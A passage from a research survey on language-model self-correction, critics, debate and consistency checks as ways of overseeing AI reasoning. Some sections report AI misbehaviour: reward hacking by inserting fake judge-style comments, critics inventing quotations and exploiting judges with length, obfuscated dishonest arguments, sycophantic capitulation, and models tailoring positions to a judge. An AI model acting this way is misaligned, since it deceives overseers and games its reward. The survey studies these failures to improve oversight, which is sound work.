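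Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate each type of BBEH puzzle for how easily someone could check an answer and how much reasoning the puzzle required. Review helped more on types that were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and on types that required more reasoning (0.54). On types that scored low for both, such as recommending films, review tended to have no effect or to make results worse. These findings leave it unclear whether review would help with conceptual questions, which require a lot of reasoning but have answers that nobody can check.

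In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words, and no clue is plainly the right one. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell. The model seems to have treated the request as one for a different clue. None of the other four models lost points in this way.

Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five, made only small gains. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had little room for improvement and that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason. Models have improved since then, so the rates in the table may be out of date, but the formula applies to any model.

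Another approach is to make errors easier to find by changing how the model writes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The model writes one step per paragraph, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each. If it later judges its answer wrong, it names the first bad step. A program then deletes everything from that step onwards, and the model continues from what is left. The researchers tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on maths, science and common-sense questions.

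When the models were told which of their answers were wrong, based on an answer key, they corrected about a third more of those answers in this format than in ordinary continuous text. Finding the first error mattered because a model that restarted from a point before that error was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer as one that restarted from a later point and kept the error.

Without the answer key, the models had to decide which answers needed work. They objected to 75.7 per cent of the wrong answers, but also to about a quarter of the right ones. The procedure corrected 10.8 per cent of the answers that began wrong, but made 3.9 per cent of those that began right wrong. By the formula, it raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73 per cent of the first answers are right. Over repeated rounds, the models also got worse at recognising right answers. Part of this decline is probably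 a selection effect, since the right answers that a model easily recognises leave the process early. Samanta and colleagues leave larger frontier models and open-ended subjects to future work.

### Confidence that does not register a mistake

A model could avoid most of the damage from review if it knew when it had probably gone wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models state their confidence after every step of a maths solution. Claude Opus 5.5, given the correct solutions, located the step with the first error in each of 2,017 faulty attempts. The models' average stated confidence at those steps ranged from 95 to 99.9 per cent.

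Theron used AUROC to test whether the models' confidence was even slightly lower on bad steps. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad step received less confidence than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561, so their stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

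Theron then altered the ratings. A program cut off a faulty solution right after the bad step, replaced the model's rating with either 95 or 10 per cent, and let the model continue. The low rating gave no hint about what was wrong, yet it raised the share of correct final answers by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points compared with the high one. A low rating after a sound step led models to abandon good reasoning. In the worst case, when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if confidence was low, the share of correct answers fell by 22.8 points.

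An outside monitor that inserted doubt would therefore help overall only if more than *C*/(*G* + *C*) of its warnings were correct, where *G* is the number of points gained when doubt follows a bad step and *C* is the number lost when it follows a sound one. For Llama 3.1 8B under the instruction to re-examine, *G* is 15.9 and *C* is 22.8, so the threshold is 59 per cent. The threshold ranged from 20.5 to 81.4 per cent across the four models and two kinds of prompt.

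The models in this experiment were small, with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Larger reasoning models may well report their confidence more accurately, but they would still face the trade-off between catching errors and discarding good work.

A model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, can also contain information about its errors that its ratings leave out. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to read this information. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used probes on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They also showed the model its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was right. It approved 98 per cent of its right answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Because it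 rejected so few right answers, a second attempt still raised accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent.

The probe read the activations at the line break immediately after an answer, before the model was asked to check it. Among wrong answers, it predicted which ones the model would go on to reject with an AUROC of 0.958. The best prediction from stated confidence and other outward signs scored 0.715. The probe's high score doesn't show that it can tell whether an answer is true, because it was predicting only what the model would say about the answer. The probe scored 0.614 on a harder test, which was to predict which wrong answers the model would successfully correct once it had decided to change them. The outward signs were no better than chance on that test.

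Kumaran and colleagues think the model uses two partly separate processes, which they compare to recall and recognition in human memory. People who can't recall a name may still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong. Similarly, one process produces an answer and the other evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question. The first could not detect errors on its own, because it always produces the answer it rates most highly. The model's stated confidence reflects only part of what the second process has computed.

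The researchers reproduced the main findings on a 7-billion-parameter model, but they chose trivia questions because answering them involves no written reasoning to revisit. It is still unclear whether a model's activations contain similar information about a bad step in a philosophical argument.

### Keeping a conclusion that one judges unjustified

If a model's self-assessment uses only part of the relevant information, it isn't obvious that the model should always obey it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli argues that an agent can be made worse by the veto, a rule that it must drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. The veto is the natural way to build a self-correcting agent, and it is meant to prevent *epistemic akrasia*, which is believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it.

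Agolli imagines an AI agent that examines some software and correctly works out that it has a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, without identifying a specific error, that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The agent accepts this mistaken warning when assessing its own reasoning, but still believes that the hole exists.

Philosophers disagree about which attitude the agent should give up. Some think the warning destroys the agent's justification, so the agent must drop the belief. Others think it should drop the mistaken self-assessment instead, and still others that it can reasonably keep both. Agolli thinks the best defence of the veto avoids this dispute. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones has to obey all of them or none, and if most are accurate it does better to obey. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio gives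 a reason to think people are normally in this position. To do better, they would have to be sensitive to an error they had failed to detect.

Agolli replies that this may not be true of language models. A model may contain information about its errors, and even use it to decide which conclusions to keep, without being able to draw on it when assessing itself. People tend to assume that their own self-assessments draw on whatever sensitivity they have to their errors. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the model was asked directly.

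For example, suppose an agent receives warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, of which 100 came from sound reasoning and 900 from defective reasoning. It earns one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a defective one, and scores nothing for dropping a conclusion.

- An agent that obeys every warning scores 0.
- An agent that ignores every warning scores 100 − 900 = −800.
- An agent with an internal signal that is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the defective ones can keep only the conclusions that have the signal. It keeps 95 sound and 45 defective ones and scores 50.

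Suppose the agent also has a self-assessment that lacks this signal but has some other evidence, and that its verdicts are right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. It rejects 101 of the conclusions that the agent would keep, and 57 of those rejections are wrong. Enforcing the veto would cut the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is reliable overall, but its veto changes the outcome only when it disagrees with the agent, which is when it is most likely to be wrong.

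The example depends on a very good signal, because with these proportions the signal must be more than nine times as common among sound conclusions as among defective ones to score better than obedience. A signal present in 80 per cent of sound conclusions and 20 per cent of defective ones would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 defective ones, for a score of −100. Agolli also accepts that existing experiments measure whether a model's answers were correct, and that no study has yet measured a signal of whether its reasoning was sound. The argument therefore shows that the veto can do harm, but not that it harms any existing model.

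Agolli recommends that the agent treat a negative self-assessment as a reason for further scrutiny. In the example, the agent benefits from keeping the 101 disputed conclusions but verifying them before reporting them. This advice is harder to follow in philosophy, where there is no reliable way to verify conclusions. Training a model until its conclusions and self-assessments agreed would not be enough either, because the model could learn to approve whatever it had already concluded.

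### Right answers abandoned under challenge

Users often prompt a model to review its answer by expressing doubt. Researchers mostly study the model's response as *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, trivia questions and then pushed back on their answers. The models changed 43.1 and 41.8 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong answers. At those rates, pushing back improves accuracy only if fewer than about 23 per cent of the first answers are right.

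Part of the harm in such experiments may come from cutting the model's reply short. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to models with up to 8 billion parameters and answered every response, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited one model, Qwen3-4B, to 96 tokens per reply in one condition and 1,024 in another.

| Qwen3-4B after the challenge | 96 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
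|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

When allowed longer replies, the model abandoned somewhat more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. The small loss with short replies is within the margin of error, but the gain with long replies is not. Even with long replies, the model abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers to which it had initially assigned a probability of at least 90 per cent.

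Attempts to make models less sycophantic can also make them less likely to correct their mistakes. When Lee altered the activations of Qwen3-4B, the rate at which it abandoned right answers fell from 6.1 per cent to zero. But the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so accuracy did not improve. The model had to answer without reasoning first in this test. It may be easier to stop a model abandoning right answers without also stopping it correcting wrong ones when it can reason at length.

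### When the question is a moral one

Almost all the evidence on self-correction comes from questions with known answers, such as maths problems, logic puzzles, trivia and exams. Researchers needed those answers to count the errors the models fixed and the errors they introduced.

The term "moral self-correction" can be misleading here. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for reducing toxic language and social bias, which researchers can measure directly, and supports the view that the correction is superficial. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) cites evidence that models cannot identify which group a stereotype targets even while correcting it. Neither finding shows much about whether a model can improve a contested moral argument.

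In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models, none stronger than GPT-4o, moral and factual questions and told them that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave in to 40.2 per cent of pushes from wrong to right and 31.8 per cent of pushes from right to wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models respond to moral pressure whether or not it points in a good direction.

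That conclusion is doubtful. Each moral question had two possible answers, and before any pressure the models agreed with the benchmark's labels only 50.3 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. If the labels are unrelated to how a model judges the questions, then "towards the label" and "away from it" are arbitrary directions, and the two rates will be about equal whatever the model does.

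The study still gives good evidence that the models yielded easily. They changed more than a third of their moral answers when told only what experts or most people thought, a kind of appeal that LMCA's raters give no credit. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the figure to about half. When Kim and Flanigan read a sample of the reasoning on moral questions, they usually found that the pressure had influenced the argument itself. Telling the models to judge independently reduced the changes to about 17 per cent.

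Some faults can be detected without labels. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate their views on 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then falsely told each model that it had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o came to favour the invented answer over its real one in 90 per cent of trials. Five of the other models, most of them newer, did so in 12 to 42 per cent.

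Next, the researchers argued for the model's original position. Seven of the eight models kept between 26 and 47 per cent of the planted views, and so defended positions they had never reached themselves. Even without knowing the right answer, we can see that a report of a model's earlier judgement shouldn't outweigh its own reasons so often. Such a report is perhaps weak evidence, since it suggests that the matter once looked different, but it doesn't bear on the dilemma itself.

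Wang and Koch also found that models moved readily towards positions close to their own and much less towards distant ones. This makes a model's views stable, but a model that starts with a badly mistaken view would be slow to abandon it. The experiment measured only whether views moved. To learn whether self-review improves them, researchers would need experts to judge a model's arguments from before and after the review, without knowing which were which.

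Such an experiment would also have to separate the effect of finding an error from the effect of presenting the question differently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. In 37.9 per cent of them, the verdict stayed the same after small changes of wording but changed when the story was told from another point of view. A request to reconsider also changes the model's input, so a new verdict after review need not mean that the model found an error in the old one.

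## Critics, counterexamples and debate between models

A separate critic gives better evidence of an error than a model changing its own answer, because the critic has to write down its objection, which a person or another model can then examine. The critic can be a fresh copy of the same model, without the earlier work in its context, or a different model.

Philosophers have long used counterexamples to test and revise definitions. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as paying back debts, and Socrates asks about someone who lends a weapon while sane and demands it back while mad. Returning the weapon would pay a debt but would hardly be just, so the definition needs to be revised. Graduate students in philosophy sometimes make a game of this to pass the time, and in *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it.

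### Attacking and repairing a definition

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. A friend, for instance, was "a person you like who also likes you". Each round then had two steps:

1. One instance of a model describes a concrete situation that the definition gets wrong, because it either covers something that isn't a case of the concept or leaves out something that is.
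2. Another instance revises the definition to deal with the counterexample. Its instructions tell it not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

The next round starts from the revised definition. In one set of chains, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs for 10 rounds. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash alternated at random for 50 rounds. The models received only the current definition in half of the chains, and every earlier counterexample and repair as well in the other half. The share of valid counterexamples was almost the same with or without this history.

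One chain began by defining a game as an activity done for fun. The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow. The counterexample to the repaired definition was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. This objection works only if such play counts as a game, and four of the five people who rated it said it doesn't. Opus, as a judge, accepted the objection and appealed to psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

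The five raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. They rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains without knowing which round each came from. On average they judged 32 per cent of them valid, while Opus judged 60 per cent valid.

Most of the gap came from Opus accepting too many counterexamples by the raters' standards. The five raters made 300 judgements and disagreed with Opus in 108. In 96 of those cases, the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. Raters agreed with nine in ten of Opus's rejections but slightly less than half of its acceptances, so its rejections were much more informative.

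The raters also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.38 for pairs of raters and 0.42 between Opus and the majority view. In one disputed case, accusing was defined as saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought the counterexample was valid, one thought the mother was making an accusation that the definition covered, and one found the definition ambiguous. The 32 per cent figure is therefore imprecise, but random disagreement would not produce a split as lopsided as 96 to 12.

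### Repairs that the definition did not need

Valid counterexamples became rarer as the chains went on. In the Opus chains, the model judge accepted 69 per cent of the counterexamples in the first round, but only 17 to 30 per cent from the sixth round onwards. In the mixed chains, the share fell from 48 per cent in the first round to 9 per cent in the last. Some decline would be expected if the definitions were improving, because a better definition has fewer real counterexamples. But the critics were instructed to give a counterexample in every round, and they kept doing so.

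The procedure also had no step for deciding whether to accept an objection, so the next instance had to revise the definition even when the objection was spurious. For example, one definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and a critic offered the counterexample of a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The human raters and Opus all rejected this, since two miles can count as close in the country. A model that must respond to it anyway has to add something, perhaps a clause about rural distances, which the next critic can then attack.

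Over 50 rounds, the definitions in the mixed chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. As the definitions grew longer, they increasingly resembled lists of special cases, despite the instructions. In the Opus chains, the definition of an expert gained and lost the requirement to understand principles about four times per chain, which suggests that some repairs undid earlier ones.

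No human rated the accuracy of the definitions, so that result depends on a judge that was lenient about counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald had no human chains for comparison, and philosophers might also do badly if they had to produce 50 objections in a row. Some of the concepts may not have a correct definition. Wittgenstein argued that games share only overlapping resemblances, although the philosopher Bernard Suits defended a definition of "game".

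An obvious improvement is to have a judge check each counterexample before any repair. Opus would be an unreliable judge, because in the early rounds a typical human rater would still reject more than half of the counterexamples it accepted.

### Critics that help people find flaws

Researchers first developed critic models to assist human evaluators, who could ignore bad objections. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to point out inaccuracies and omissions in summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than they did unaided. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and used the results to train critics to detect errors.

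*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that both projects found that critiques help, but that critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which of these effects will outweigh the other as models improve.

Researchers can score a critique by checking whether it identifies a bug they planted. Recchia and colleagues extended this approach to five datasets covering medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each dataset contains long solutions or arguments, some sound and some flawed, and experts recorded the flaw in most of the flawed ones. The flaws include both planted errors and mistakes that models made unprompted.

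The researchers could therefore test whether a critic notices that something is wrong and whether it names the right error. The table shows how human experts did on both. For surgery, the figures reflect the majority view of three clinicians.

| Material | Correctly judged sound or flawed | Named the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hard medical exam questions | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
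| Legal arguments | 90% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments | 91% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar | 92% | 87% |

Some of the gap between the columns may reflect different descriptions of the same flaw, or arguments with several flaws. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched. Still, agreeing that an argument fails is clearly easier than agreeing on why. Models showed a similar gap when checking science solutions. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but much worse at identifying the flaw.

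The hardest task involved arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Human experts named the recorded flaw only 26 per cent of the time, and models often missed the same subtle errors. Such arguments are common. Programmers found problems with about half of 648 arguments in which GPT-4 had correctly said whether a program worked. Readers can tell that an argument contains a mistake if they know its conclusion is wrong, but they can't do this on a conceptual question with no known answer.

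By early 2025, the best models matched or beat the human experts on most of these datasets, though Lojban was a clear exception. The collection is now more useful for testing whether a critic can help a weaker judge than for finding the limits of the strongest models.

### Two models and a judge

A critic can be wrong, so it helps to let another model reply. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which has the better case. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem alone, because each side can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training models to win debates should teach them to defend true answers.

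Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount that in early studies, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When everyone had the same information in these studies, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge without a debate.

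Two newer studies tested people who started with opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had roughly half of the judges start with a false general belief about the subject.

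| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
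| Gemma 3 4B (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the Covid study, when a lone adviser argued for a false answer to judges who had begun with the true one, only 49 per cent of them kept the true answer. Debate adds an opponent, so someone always argues for the true answer, provided that one of the two answers is true.

Random guessing would have produced more than half of the 16-point gain for people in the newer study, because each question had two options and the judges started at 41.3 per cent. Another group provides better evidence. They rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after reading the debate, although this increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the question with other judges afterwards brought no further improvement.

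Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, and Gemma, a very small model, ended up with accuracy close to guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, whereas the larger models already knew most of these facts. In the Covid study, by contrast, a model judge playing a person with particular views was right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate.

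### Rhetoric that works for either side

Judges can also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates around detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding professional jargon, trying to fix an early impression in the reader's mind, or using fallacies such as straw men and false dilemmas. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

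The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the tricks from one debater to the other changes the vote by about 17 points, and the 8.6 figure is half of that difference.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six model judges. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their advantage may have been deserved. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. But the combined result is a problem for using debate to find the right answer, because a debater can use them whether or not it is right.

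### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some model judges and not others. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic could agree with the solution, unlike the critics in the Counterexample Game. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions, and compared debate with a version in which the solver defended its answer unopposed.

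Debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. Neither was true in the unsuccessful pairs. As a judge without a critic, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with 16 to 31 per cent when there was a critic. With a critic, the model started summarising the critic's opinion and treating it as evidence.

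Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their other main finding is that the critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts. In the successful pairs, the critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, with few invented objections. The freedom to agree may explain why it invented so few, but the tasks differ so much from defining "neighbour" that only a direct comparison could confirm this.

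### Training a critic to win

The models in these experiments had not been trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a Google model to solve hard maths problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If it sided with the solver six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure what happened during training.

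Without a critic, the solver soon learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors. It inserted comments made to look like the judge's, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the solver was trained directly on the answer key. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

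However, the critic did not become an honest reviewer. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the solver lost. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about whether the question meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

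Debate also needed a word limit to work. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that models will exploit the judge unless developers constrain them.

In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic when it persuaded the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although the same model readily learned to say whether a solution was right. Getting a weak judge to recognise an error seems to be a separate problem from finding the error.

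### Arguments too tangled to refute

When an argument is too long for the judge to read, the models can use *recursive debate*. One debater breaks its claim into smaller subclaims, the other attacks one of them, and they repeat the process until they reach a point that the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two models arguing about a large change to some software. The dispute narrows to which version of a library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

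A dishonest debater can defeat this procedure with an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose it supports a false claim with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can work out which. The honest debater may have the correct answer, but it has to choose a step to attack, and a random choice hits the false one only 1 time in 100. If it picks a sound step, the attack fails and the judge sides with the dishonest debater. In 2020, Barnes described debate experiments in which obfuscated arguments arose naturally.

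*Prover-estimator debate* moves the burden to the debater who made the argument:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

The estimator can express doubt across the 100 steps and no longer has to find the false one. The prover has to show that a particular probability is wrong, and if neither side can locate a mistake, the estimator wins. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably show this error, so it gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

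Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this procedure, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using not much more computation than its opponent. The proof of the second result constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so it applies only when the prover has committed to a strategy first.

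A "suitable" argument must be *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, is unstable. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90 per cent chance, but at 99 per cent per step it has only a 37 per cent chance. An argument that rests on many overlapping tests of a program can be stable because its conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any one test. The procedure rejects correct arguments if the prover can find only unstable versions of them. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

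Distrust of long, delicate chains of argument seems reasonable in philosophy too, but the theory's other assumptions fit philosophy less well. The theory covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone can check by consulting human judgement on small points, and it treats those judgements as the standard of truth. Philosophers generally lack such proofs. The small points can also be as contested as the original question. LMCA's thought experiment about the person born without legs was a single step of an argument, yet the raters disagreed about it. Splitting up a question also helps less when the evidence for its parts is correlated.

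### Debates that nobody can score

All the accuracy figures for debate above come from questions with known answers. In the earlier study *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They couldn't tell whether the judge was right, so they examined what made a debater win.

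Carro and colleagues recorded each debater's own view by asking every question five times and then again in different words. They dropped questions on which any model answered inconsistently, which left 145 of 300. Four models then debated in pairs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed earlier. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard, if lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe.

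That would be good news on a factual question, because capable models' beliefs are often true, but on a moral question it means only that debate favours what the models already think. If both debaters share a mistaken opinion, the side arguing for it has the advantage. The judge may share it too, since different developers' models learn from much of the same text, and the debater might then be winning because the judge already agreed.

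GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, and tended to rate the one that went against that model's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. This makes the other model judge's verdicts, which favoured sincere arguments, even harder to interpret, because there is no answer key to show which judge to trust.

Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the model tended to choose the position that would suit the judge.

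Researchers can detect some faults in a debate without knowing the right answer. The order of speaking shouldn't decide a moral question, but when the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Similar checks swap the sides' positions on the page or move a rhetorical trick from one side to the other. These checks can expose an unreliable judge, but they don't rule out mistakes that the judge shares with the debaters.

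The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified are harder to check. A judge's written reasoning shows whether it tests objections for itself, but not whether the critic is better than the judge. On philosophical definitions the evidence is discouraging, since human raters accepted only about a third of a strong model's early counterexamples. Kenton and colleagues also leave open whether the benefits of debate training carry over to tasks without known answers. They knew that their critic was exploiting the judge partly because they had the correct answers.

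On conceptual questions, debate may be more useful for producing objections than for reaching verdicts. A critic could output either one specific objection or "no objection", and someone could rate the objection before any model revises the argument. This would avoid the needless repairs seen in the Counterexample Game, and leaving out the rebuttals would probably do little harm. Researchers could test such a critic by planting errors in philosophical arguments or by having experts rate its objections blind. However, an argument with one planted error may well contain others that nobody has noticed.

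## Consistency and agreement as substitutes for truth

Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely it is that some future AI system will hide its goals from its developers, and the model answers 0.3. The researcher then asks a separate instance of the model how likely it is that a system will do this and that the developers will fail to notice, and it answers 0.4. Nobody knows the right probabilities, but these two can't both be right, because the second outcome requires the first and so can't be more likely. The researcher uses separate instances because one that could see the first answer might adjust the second to fit it.

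Bets can measure how much a model's probabilities conflict. Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 30% and "A and B" a probability of 40%, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices that pay £1 if the claim is true. A trader who buys the ticket on A for 30p and sells the model the ticket on "A and B" for 40p gains at least 10p whatever happens. If both claims are true, the payouts cancel. If only A is true, the trader collects another £1. If A is false, neither ticket pays. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, used Dutch books to test models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Asking about the same claim in different formats, or about its negation, allowed guaranteed profits of up to 15p per £1 staked.

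*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this logic to systems that are better than any person at their task. People cannot reliably grade such a system's answers, but they can tell that it is wrong somewhere if it asserts both a claim and its negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and others, 2024) applies the same logic to predictions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

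### Testing views on conceptual questions

Cooper and colleagues built a consistency test for conceptual questions, called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). It consists of constraints, which are sets of questions with a rule that the answers must obey, such as P(A) ≥ P(A and B). All the questions ask for probabilities or preference orderings. For preferences, a set of answers is inconsistent if, for example, it ranks policy X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

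Language models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then reviewed and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the published scores. Those scores feed into a combined index of conceptual reasoning. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. The best models of August 2026 were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will reach it.

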